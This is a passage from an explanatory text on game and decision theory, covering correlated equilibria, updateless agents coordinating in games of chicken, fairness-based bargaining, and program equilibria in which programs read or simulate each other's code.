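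Whether private signals help depends on the payoffs. If each player got only 4.5 when both yielded, the payoffs in every outcome except the crash would total 9, and no device could do better than the public coin. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of chicken in which a public and a private device have the same expected payoffs, the best that any correlated equilibrium of that game can offer.

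### Rational players without a device

Aumann's main result in 1987 was that correlated equilibrium describes players who act on what they know, even without a mediator to send them recommendations.

Aumann starts with a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything the players might be unsure about, including what each of them does. A player's information rules out some of the states. The players have a common prior over the states. A player is *Bayes rational* if its action has the highest expected payoff given its information. Aumann proves that if every player is Bayes rational in every state, the probabilities of their joint actions form a correlated equilibrium. Assuming rationality in every state is equivalent to assuming that it is common knowledge.

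The proof treats the player's own action as its recommendation. Whenever player 1 chooses a, a is at least as good as any alternative a′ given player 1's information. Weighting each of these comparisons by the probability of that information and adding them up gives the inequality for a. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise from rational players with suitable information.

In Aumann's account, each player picks a definite action without having to toss a coin, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about that action.

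Aumann considered the objection that a player's own choice seems to be evidence about what the others will do. He replied that the evidence is the information that led to the choice. His inequalities compare a with a′ while holding the player's beliefs about the others fixed. A causal agent reasons this way, but an evidential agent facing a near-copy of itself does not.

The common prior is a strong assumption. In chicken, it limits crashes to at most one time in five, because x must be at least 2c and the probabilities add up to one. Aumann defended the assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If each player has its own prior, the theorem gives only a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, in which each player maximizes its expected payoff according to its own probabilities.

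Aumann uses a game to show how little this rules out. Player 1 gets the amounts below and player 2 loses them.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Player 1 can guarantee a win of at least 1 by playing top, and player 2 can limit the loss to 1 by playing left. With a common prior, top-left is the only correlated equilibrium. But if the players have different priors, they could use only the four large entries, with player 1 believing that they will land on a 9 with probability 2/3 and player 2 believing that they will land on a −9 with probability 2/3. Each then expects to win 3, although their winnings must add up to zero, and neither sees a reason to change.

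*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) derives the common prior instead of assuming it. In its model, an outside observer offers bets to the players. A player who chooses a over a′ should accept a bet that pays what a earns minus what a′ would have earned against the same actions by the others. An outcome is *jointly coherent* if the observer cannot combine such bets to win money from the group in that outcome while never losing money in any other. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. Players who cannot be exploited in this way therefore behave as if they had a common prior.

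### Comparing whole rules from the prior

Aumann's players update on their information before they act. An updateless player instead compares complete rules that assign an action to each recommendation. With Aumann's device for chicken, and a driver 2 who always obeys, driver 1 has four deterministic rules:

| Driver 1's rule | After "yield" | After "dare" | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
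| Obey | 8/3 | 7/3 | 5 |
| Always yield | 8/3 | 6/3 | 4.67 |
| Always dare | 7/3 | 7/3 | 4.67 |
| Do the opposite | 7/3 | 6/3 | 4.33 |

The middle columns show how much each recommendation contributes to the rule's total value. Because driver 2's policy is fixed, what driver 1 does after "yield" has no effect on what it earns after "dare". So obeying is the best rule exactly when it is the best response to each recommendation separately.

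This holds for any such device. If a rule g(a) did better than obeying, it would have to gain after at least one recommendation, which would violate the inequality for that recommendation. Updating and updateless players therefore have the same correlated equilibria, as long as each takes the others' policies as fixed. Aumann's formal 1987 definition already compares whole rules by their expected payoff before the recommendation arrives, and he proves that checking each recommendation gives the same answer.

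*Coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker condition, and choosing from the prior does not lead to it. It applies when a player must decide before seeing the recommendation whether to follow the device or take one fixed action regardless. The player compares obeying with each fixed action a′:

Σ_{a,b} P(a, b) · u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ_{a,b} P(a, b) · u₁(a′, b)

If each player has only two actions, this is the same as correlated equilibrium. In chicken, for example, a driver who switches from obeying to always daring changes only what they do when told to yield.

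The difference appears when each driver can also accelerate, which earns 8 if the other yields and −4 if the other dares. Always accelerating against a driver who obeys Aumann's device earns an average of 8 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 4, while obeying the device earns 5, so a driver who must decide before hearing the signal prefers to obey. But a driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and does better by accelerating, which earns 8 instead of 7. The device therefore still gives a coarse correlated equilibrium but no longer gives a correlated equilibrium.

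An updateless driver would not follow the device here, because the driver can choose the rule "yield after 'yield', accelerate after 'dare'" before hearing anything, and that rule is worth 8/3 + 8/3 = 5.33. The coarse condition fits a driver who gives the device control of the car before it makes its draw.

### Signals in the prisoner's dilemma

No signal can support cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each player takes the other's policy as fixed. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who hears "cooperate" gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so the inequality fails for any device that ever recommends cooperation. Nau and McCardle's observer would win money from a player who cooperates, whatever the other player did, because cooperating implies accepting a bet that loses either 2 or 1.

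An agent that cooperates because its near-copy's act varies with its own has no reason to accept that bet, because the bet compares the agent's two options while holding the near-copy's act fixed. This kind of dependence between acts can also make a coin useful to players with different interests.

Aumann gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If a public coin flip decides which player defects while the other cooperates, each expects 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. This arrangement isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the player assigned to cooperate would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

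Now suppose that player 2 follows the coin unless it finds out in advance that player 1's policy is to do anything else, in which case player 2 always defects. Let r be the probability that it finds out. Player 1's best alternative to following the coin is always to defect, which is worth

3.5(1 − r) + r = 3.5 − 2.5r

Following the coin is better when r is above 0.2. An updating player 1 still defects when the coin toss assigns it to cooperate, because player 2 defects on that toss regardless. The updateless player cooperates, because a policy of defecting there would lose it the 6 it can earn when the coin lands the other way.

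If the players aim for mutual cooperation without a coin, player 1 gets 2 by cooperating and expects 6(1 − r) + r = 6 − 5r from defecting, so r must exceed 0.8. With the shared coin, the players can gain more, and player 2 doesn't have to detect departures as reliably. But the coin is not enough without some chance of detection, because at r = 0 the updateless player defects too.

### Which equilibrium will they choose?

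Players who are willing to keep an arrangement must still settle on one. Duffy and colleagues note that adding a device to a game creates new equilibria, which may be better than the old ones but also make it harder to coordinate. In chicken with a public coin, any of the three Nash equilibria can follow heads and any can follow tails, which makes nine combinations. The drivers need a common mapping from the coin to their actions, but each prefers a different one.

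Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that updateless decision theory doesn't solve this problem. An updateless agent does well against an opponent that learns its policy and responds to it. In chicken, always daring makes such an opponent yield and earns the agent 7. But two updateless agents must choose their policies at the same time. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking, and thinks it is a bad way to coordinate.

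Other agents also choose without seeing each other's choices, but they can use experience to guess what the others will do. Many accounts of how players reach an equilibrium rely on such learning, with the players repeating the game in reality or in imagination. Demski notes that this learning often leads to a correlated equilibrium, but he doubts that it would help an updateless agent, because learning is a form of updating. Also, by the folk theorem, rational players of a repeated game can settle into any of a very large number of equilibria, some of them very bad.

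Demski thinks the deeper difficulty is the assumption of a common prior. We can reasonably assume that one agent shares a prior with itself, so it can coordinate its own actions by choosing a policy from behind a "veil of ignorance". But when several agents each do this, nothing guarantees that their priors match. People have similar beliefs in practice because they have long experience of the same world, and the veil hides that experience.

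This argument is strongest when the agents' policies affect each other's choices. When an updateless agent's action after one observation doesn't affect what happens after any other, its best policy is to act as if it had updated, so agents with different priors can come to act alike as shared evidence accumulates. But an agent that expects others to respond to its policy has a reason to ignore some of that evidence.

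cousin_it replied that multiplayer games have no best player, because how well a player does depends on which others exist. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. In chicken, for example, the best move is to dare if the other driver will yield, and otherwise to yield. Demski answered that no strategy works in every environment for a single agent either, but decision theory still defines what is best given the agent's beliefs. He wanted an equally satisfying account of games.

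An updateless agent with a prior over the other driver's policy has a best choice in chicken. If the other driver dares with probability q, yielding is worth 6 − 4q and daring is worth 7 − 7q, so daring is better when q is below 1/3. If two agents each assign a 10% chance to the other daring, both dare, expecting 6.3, and both get 0. Each agent chooses correctly given its prior, but that prior leads it to an action that the other agent's prior treats as unlikely.

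Martín Soto, who was concerned with how advanced AI systems might bargain, made this central to his case against relying on updatelessness. An agent may worry that if it thinks about its opponent longer, it will learn that the opponent is going to dare, and will then feel forced to yield. It can avoid this by immediately committing to dare, based on its first vague opinions. If every agent has a high enough prior that the others will yield, they all commit to daring and end up in conflict. Soto accepted that such priors might be rare.

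DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also argues that two updateless agents who refuse to let their demands depend on each other's are again playing simultaneous chicken, with no guarantee that they have the same priors. DiGiovanni distinguishes this from the prisoner's dilemma, where the players agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection and need only a way to make their cooperation conditional. In chicken, they disagree about which good outcome to aim for, and better commitment technology doesn't resolve that disagreement.

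Agents can disagree about a signal's probabilities and still coordinate, as long as they agree on what to do when they see it. Suppose both drivers can see a public light that shows A or B, and both follow the rule that driver 1 dares on A and driver 2 dares on B. If driver 1 thinks A has probability 0.95 and driver 2 thinks B does, each expects 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 2 = 6.75. At least one of them will average less than that, but they never crash.

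### Fair lotteries

A commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents playing chicken first try a joint lottery that gives each an equal chance to go straight while the other swerves. If the other agent has instead committed to going straight whatever happens, the commenter would also go straight often enough that the other agent would have done better to accept the lottery.

With the payoffs above, the lottery gives each driver 4.5 on average. If an agent dares with probability t against a driver who always dares, that driver gets 7(1 − t) on average, which is below 4.5 when t exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. Punishing at that threshold also lowers the agent's own payoff from 2 to 2(1 − t), or about 1.29. A better joint plan needs a weaker threat to protect it. If the agents could use the best private recommendations, which give each driver 5.25 on average, any t above 1/4 would be enough.

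The threat works only on a driver who takes it into account before committing. Soto asked why an agent should still go straight once it knows the other has committed, unless it values fairness for its own sake. An updateless agent has a reason to go straight if it expects, under its prior, that such a policy deters enough drivers. But Soto added that the other agent might punish an agent whose notion of fairness is too far from its own.

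This difficulty doesn't show up in the original game because both drivers have the same payoffs. Suppose driver 2 is in a hurry and gets 12 instead of 7 for daring while driver 1 yields. If the lottery lets driver 1 go first with probability p, driver 1's expected payoff is 2 + 5p and driver 2's is 12 − 10p.

| Idea of a fair lottery | p | Driver 1 expects | Driver 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 2/3 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
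| Equal chances | 1/2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Largest product of payoffs | 2/5 | 4 | 8 |
| Largest total | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The drivers can crash even if they share a random number and each follows a fair rule. Suppose R is uniform between 0 and 1. Driver 1 wants equal payoffs and dares when R is below 2/3. Driver 2 wants equal chances and dares when R is above 1/2. Both dare when R is between 1/2 and 2/3, so they crash one time in six. Driver 1's expected payoff is then about 4.17 and driver 2's is 5. Driver 1 could get 4.5 by adopting driver 2's rule, and driver 2 could get 5.33 by adopting driver 1's. But each would rather the other gave way, so choosing between the fair rules is another game of chicken.

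One game-theoretic method for choosing among such lotteries is Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It gives p = 2/5 if no agreement means a crash, as in the table, but p = 1/2 if it means each gets 2. When one LessWrong commenter recommended this solution, another asked how to choose the no-agreement outcome in a game with several equilibria. The reply was that Nash's 1953 paper derives it from the players' threats. Agents who all accept Nash's method would agree on p, but the updateless rule doesn't require them to accept it.

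DiGiovanni examines the related proposal of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. This avoids conflict if nearly all agents do the same, or if the others respond to the policy as the agent using it hopes. DiGiovanni doubts both conditions. Even agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently or have met different opponents in the past. And an agent that refuses to adapt to others' demands, for fear of exploitation, should expect some of them to refuse to adapt to its own. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be uncommon, because more agents will accept a fair one.

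Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to handle modest disagreements about fairness. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, such as 100 for each side, then lists fallbacks, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Each fallback lowers both payoffs, the agent's own by more, so neither side gains by starting with a larger demand. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet at some outcome better than conflict.

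DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in a procedure for avoiding conflict. If the agent is confident that its opponent would otherwise back down, it may fear that the procedure will encourage the opponent to ask for more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the agent had stayed out, which is harder than proving what it will do.

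### Signals that the players only partly understand

In the standard theory, the players know the probabilities with which a device sends its recommendations. Giordano (2026), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, studies a designer who publishes only some facts about those probabilities. The players fill in the rest by a fixed method, such as choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits the facts, and then act optimally given that belief.

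One of Giordano's examples is a game of chicken between two firms, and the same design works for the drivers. The designer announces only that the device never tells both drivers to dare. The drivers assign equal probability to the three remaining pairs of recommendations, as in Aumann's device, so a driver told to yield obeys. But the device in fact always tells both to yield, so each driver gets 6, more than the 5.25 in the best symmetric correlated equilibrium.

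The result depends on the drivers being wrong about the device. A driver who believed it was Aumann's device would give only a 1.7% probability to hearing "yield" on each of ten uses. An updateless driver could also allow for the trick in its prior. If it gives probability z to a device that always says "yield" to both drivers, and the remaining probability to Aumann's device, it does better by daring after "yield" when z is above 1/4.

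Giordano proves that a designer with a free choice of messages can produce only jointly coherent outcomes, in Nau and McCardle's sense, or lotteries over them. The designer can achieve every such outcome at least approximately, and exactly when the payoffs are rational numbers. In chicken, the designer can guarantee a crash. Suppose each driver receives one of three messages, two meaning "yield" and one meaning "dare", and the designer discloses nothing else. Drivers who treat all nine pairs of messages as equally likely expect each other to yield with probability 2/3, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and are willing to follow any message. The designer can then send "dare" to both every time, giving each driver a payoff of 0 instead of the expected 14/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a designer can produce only mutual defection, because cooperation has probability zero in every correlated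 equilibrium.

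## Programs that read and simulate one another

A device that only sends messages cannot get players to cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each player takes the other's policy as fixed. This changes if each agent can read the other's decision procedure, because it can then respond to how the other would choose. The four conditions that usually hold in a simultaneous game include bans on observing and on predicting the other player's choice, and reading the procedure lifts only the ban on prediction.

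### Program games

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the others, along with some random numbers, and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, that program defects, and the other player gets at most 1. In the podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, said that researchers had reinvented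 program games about three times since the 1980s and found this program each time.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved how much such programs can achieve. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate his theorem for any number of players. Leaving aside programs that might never finish, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

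- The players could get these payoffs by randomising independently.
- Each player gets at least its *minimax* value, the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to by randomising independently when it responds as well as it can.

The minimax value in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, so an equilibrium can have one player always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. The first player has no reason to switch programs, because the other program defects against any code except the agreed one. But no equilibrium has one player always cooperating and the other always defecting, since the cooperator would get 0, which is below the minimax value.

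These equilibria are brittle because the programs compare text. Both programs defect if one has an extra space, or if one is written as "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if the codes match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players who talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but those who write long programs separately probably can't.

Instead of comparing text, a program can search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the claim that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. The system can prove this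 conditional, so it can also prove P. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good, so two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects would both defect. The approach is hard to use in practice, since it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network.

### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the opponent's program instead of reasoning about its text. A program that simply ran its opponent and copied the result would never finish against itself, because each copy would start another. Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma adds a random draw:

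1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program's code as its input.
3. Do whatever the simulated opponent did.

Suppose both players submit this program. Player 1's program may simulate player 2's, which may simulate player 1's, and so on. Each call stops the chain with probability ε, so the probability of at least k simulations is

(1 − ε)ᵏ

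This goes to zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average and reaches 50 about 0.5% of the time. The last call cooperates, the call before it copies that, and so on back to the real program, so both players always cooperate.

Suppose player 2 instead submits a program that cooperates with probability p. Player 1 then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)p. The simulated program makes its own random draws, unlike the simulation whose coin always matched the box-taking agent's. The two players' acts are therefore independent, and player 2 expects

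1 + 4c − p − pc

When ε is 0.1, the expected payoff rises steadily from 1.4 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply when ε is at most 1/3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated game that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The simulation takes the place of the previous round. He also converts other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs, which inherit properties of the original strategies. The method works only for strategies that depend on just the opponent's last move, so it cannot reproduce one that defects forever after a single defection, which requires the whole history.

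An extra space in the opponent's code doesn't matter, because the program responds to what its opponent does, not to how the code is written. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program also cooperates with a program that searches for proofs, and that the two programs form an equilibrium.

### Why a third player causes trouble

The obvious extension to three players is for each program to simulate both opponents. If ε is 0.1, each call stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts two more, for an average of 1.8 new calls. After ten steps, there are about 357 calls on average.

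Let h be the probability that a call finishes, including everything it starts. Either the call stops at once or both of the calls it starts must finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The two solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is correct, because Cooper and colleagues prove that h cannot exceed it. With ε at 0.1, h is 1/9, so the program runs forever eight times out of nine. If ε were at least 1/2, each program would halt with probability 1, but it would cooperate without examining the other program at least half the time.

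A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a program that sees a defection can defect too. It fails in a game where a program has to punish the right player. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone, including themselves, or keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it keep the 8, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for doing the same in a deeper simulation.

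### One random list for every simulation

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting each program choose the random numbers that its simulations receive. Each program starts with an endless list of independent random numbers between 0 and 1. It sets T to the count of numbers that come before the first one below ε.

If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to the first T.

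Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The real program computes that T is 3. Simulations that receive the list without its first number compute 2, and those that receive it without the first two compute 1. Simulations that start from 0.04 act immediately. However many branches there are, they all stop at the same number, 0.04. In Oesterheld's earlier program, each simulation drew its own numbers, so some branches could stop while others multiplied.

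The simulations act as earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. The program takes as input what every player did in each of the T rounds and applies a rule to that history, such as "cooperate until somebody defects, then punish whoever defected first". A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

The branches still stop together if each player has a private list instead of a shared one and gives it to all its simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs finish with probability 1 in this case too. With a shared list, the real programs are also in the same round and have access to the same history.

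If the program repeats every calculation, the number of calls still grows quickly with T. With three players, it makes 63 calls when T is 3 and 262,143 when T is 9. At most 3T of these calls are different, so a program that stores its results needs at most 9 calls when T is 3 and 27 when T is 9. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs use an ε below 1/2. With storage, it is finite if each rule's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the history.

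### What the programs can achieve

In the theorems, payoffs are feasible without correlation if the players can get them by randomising independently, and feasible with correlation if some joint distribution over their actions gives them.

| What the programs do | Random numbers | Payoffs possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Compare code | Private | Exactly those feasible without correlation that give each player at least its minimax value |
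| Simulate | Shared, plus private | All those feasible with correlation that give each player more than its minimax value |
| Simulate, when payoffs are additively separable | Private | All those feasible without correlation that give each player more than its minimax value |
| Simulate, for payoffs in general | Private | Not all of those in the row above |

The first three results hold for any number of players, and a three-player game proves the last. Payoffs are *additively separable* if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts, one for each player's action. It then makes no difference whether two punishments happen together. The game in which player 1 transfers 3 between the others has such payoffs, and private lists are enough for cooperation there if ε is below 1/6.

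Programs that share random numbers can achieve more than Tennenholtz's theorem allows. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 on average if a public coin decides which of them defects while the other cooperates. If they randomise independently, the highest equal payoff is 7/3 each. Because 3 is above the minimax value of 1, programs with a shared list of random numbers can support it. The coin arrangement requires some chance of detecting a player who departs from it, which the programs get by simulating one another.

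A program with a shared list may also have private random numbers. If a simulated program used these, its real action could differ from its simulated one. The simulating program therefore records only that the simulated program read its private numbers, and can punish it for doing so.

### Where private random numbers fall short

Even two players can have difficulty without a shared list. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 either keeps $3 or sends it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either keeps the $6 or returns $4. If player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, they end up with $4 and $2, which is better for both than the $3 and $0 they get if player 1 keeps it.

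Player 2 can cheat by submitting a program that keeps everything with probability q, and decides this using a number so far down the list that every simulated round contains it. When player 1's program simulates it, either every round shows cheating or none does. Player 1 therefore detects the cheating with probability at most q, independently of whether player 2 really cheats. Even if player 1 always keeps the money after detecting it, player 2 expects at least

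(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

This is 2.25 when q is 1/4, so cheating pays.

In general, these programs cannot support an outcome if a player can gain by departing from it with some probability q when each of the others punishes independently with probability q. To show that the programs can support an outcome, Cooper and colleagues require every such departure to lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of q. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign for this loss, so every feasible outcome would meet the condition as written.) In their 2024 version, they claim that equilibria then exist with exactly the desired payoffs. In the published version (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), they claim only that equilibria exist with payoffs arbitrarily close to the desired ones.

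A different pair of programs solves the trust game. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4 and runs no simulations. Player 1's program can run it twice with separate random numbers, and send the money only if it returns the $4 both times. If player 2's program instead cheated with probability q, player 2's expected payoff would be (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2.

No such solution exists for a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, up to two of the defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does.

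Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using the same trick as before. The other two each detect this with probability at most 3/4, independently, so they both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Otherwise pirate 1 averages 13, for an overall payoff of at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75

If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. The lawyers, like Alice's copies in the coffee-shop game, have to turn up together. With a shared list, both pirates see the same history and hire lawyers at the same time, so the programs can support 10 each.

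Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, programs can't support cooperation among the pirates if they use one another's code only by running it and don't punish by failing to finish. They assign each program a depth, the length of its longest chain of simulations. A program can detect a defection that begins at one depth only if its own depth is greater. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth t and beyond. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect from depth t + 1, and to deter that, pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

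Tennenholtz's programs can support payoffs of 10 each without a shared list, because comparing code reveals any change with certainty, while simulation only samples what a program might do. Exactly which payoffs simulation can support without shared randomness is still an open question, even for two players.

The players may be able to create a shared list themselves. Each writes a random string of bits into its program. Every program reads all the strings and combines them into one, putting a 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. If the other players choose their strings at random, no player can bias the combined string. The programs then use that string to generate the list.

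A finite string produces only finitely many possible lists, so there is a last possible round. A program that detected it had reached that round could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this too hard to exploit, but they haven't proved it. This list also cannot hide Alice's choice of coffee shop, since Bob's program could read the strings too.

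### How far such a program resembles an updateless agent

Oesterheld's program follows a rule fixed before the game. If the opponent cooperates in the simulation, the program cooperates too, even though defecting would earn more against an opponent whose act is already settled. An updateless agent likewise keeps to its policy when it pays in counterfactual mugging. In both cases, the policy affects how others respond, so its value depends on more than the present act.

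But the program only carries out a rule that its programmer chose. Filan remarked that the early programs in this field do not maximise expected utility, since their programmers wrote in when to cooperate. The same is true of Oesterheld's. The person who submits the program may be updateless, if they compare all the programs they could submit by expected utility under their prior.

The difference shows when the opponent always cooperates. Oesterheld's program also cooperates and gets 3, when it could get 5 by defecting. A player might add a clause telling it to defect against such opponents. The clause gains the player 2 against each unconditional cooperator. It loses the player 2 against an opponent that would otherwise cooperate, but first tests how the player's program treats unconditional cooperators and defects if it exploits them. The clause is worth adding if unconditional cooperators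 are more common than opponents that run this test.

Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of entries in a tournament would simply not work, and he thought that exploiting them would usually be worthwhile. He would worry more about being tested by an expert's program. An updateless agent uses its prior to decide whether to exploit the other program, but Oesterheld's program cooperates either way.

The players submit their programs simultaneously, so they still have to settle on an equilibrium. Reading code makes better outcomes stable, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and the ability to read code doesn't help the players choose among the equilibria.

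### Reflective oracles

Simulations take time and may never finish. A theoretical model avoids this problem by giving all the agents access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program consults the same oracle. If the question is whether a probability is above some value, and the probability exactly equals that value, the oracle may answer at random.

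The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

Suppose both drivers in chicken ask the oracle whether yielding has a higher expected payoff than daring, and act on the answer. The consistent sets of answers correspond to the game's three Nash equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, the oracle randomizes each driver's answer independently. It can't tell both drivers to yield with certainty, because each would then do better by daring.

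The same reasoning applies to other games. Each agent chooses an action that is best given the true probabilities of the others' actions, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. In the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Abram Demski used this to argue that Nash equilibrium can follow from expected utility maximisation alone. An agent with an oracle can reason about other agents the same way it reasons about anything else, so game theory doesn't need a special rule for them.

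These agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* considers an agent that doesn't maximise, called NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than the probability it expects of its opponent. Two NicerBots therefore end up cooperating with certainty. But NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because a player who cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets certain cooperation from NicerBot and has an expected payoff of 3 + 2ε instead of 3.

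cousin_it had once been excited about reflective oracles. He lost interest when he realised that an oracle would need "a will of its own" to get beyond mutual defection, pulling the players towards Pareto-optimal outcomes, those that none of them could improve on without hurting another. He saw that as imposing a solution on game theory from above. He had also predicted that research on programs that prove things about each other would produce a "zoo of solutions" instead of one best answer, and thought that events had borne him out.

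Demski was more hopeful about *cooperative oracles*, which are meant to select good equilibria. He suggested pairing one with agents that maximise expected utility given the probabilities it supplies. They would still play Nash equilibria, but ones close to Pareto-optimal among those available in the game. Demski thought this would give the equilibrium selection he saw in UDT1.1 and extend it to agents with different utility functions. He too gave significant probability to there being many different solutions, though he had recently become more optimistic.

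His proposal works well when the players agree about which equilibrium is best. In the game where Alice and Bob win the most if both press button 2, the oracle leads them to that button. The proposal doesn't meet cousin_it's demand in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In chicken, all three equilibria pass Demski's test, because none is better for both drivers than another. Drivers who consult the same oracle will at least play the same equilibrium, but the test doesn't determine which of them has to yield.
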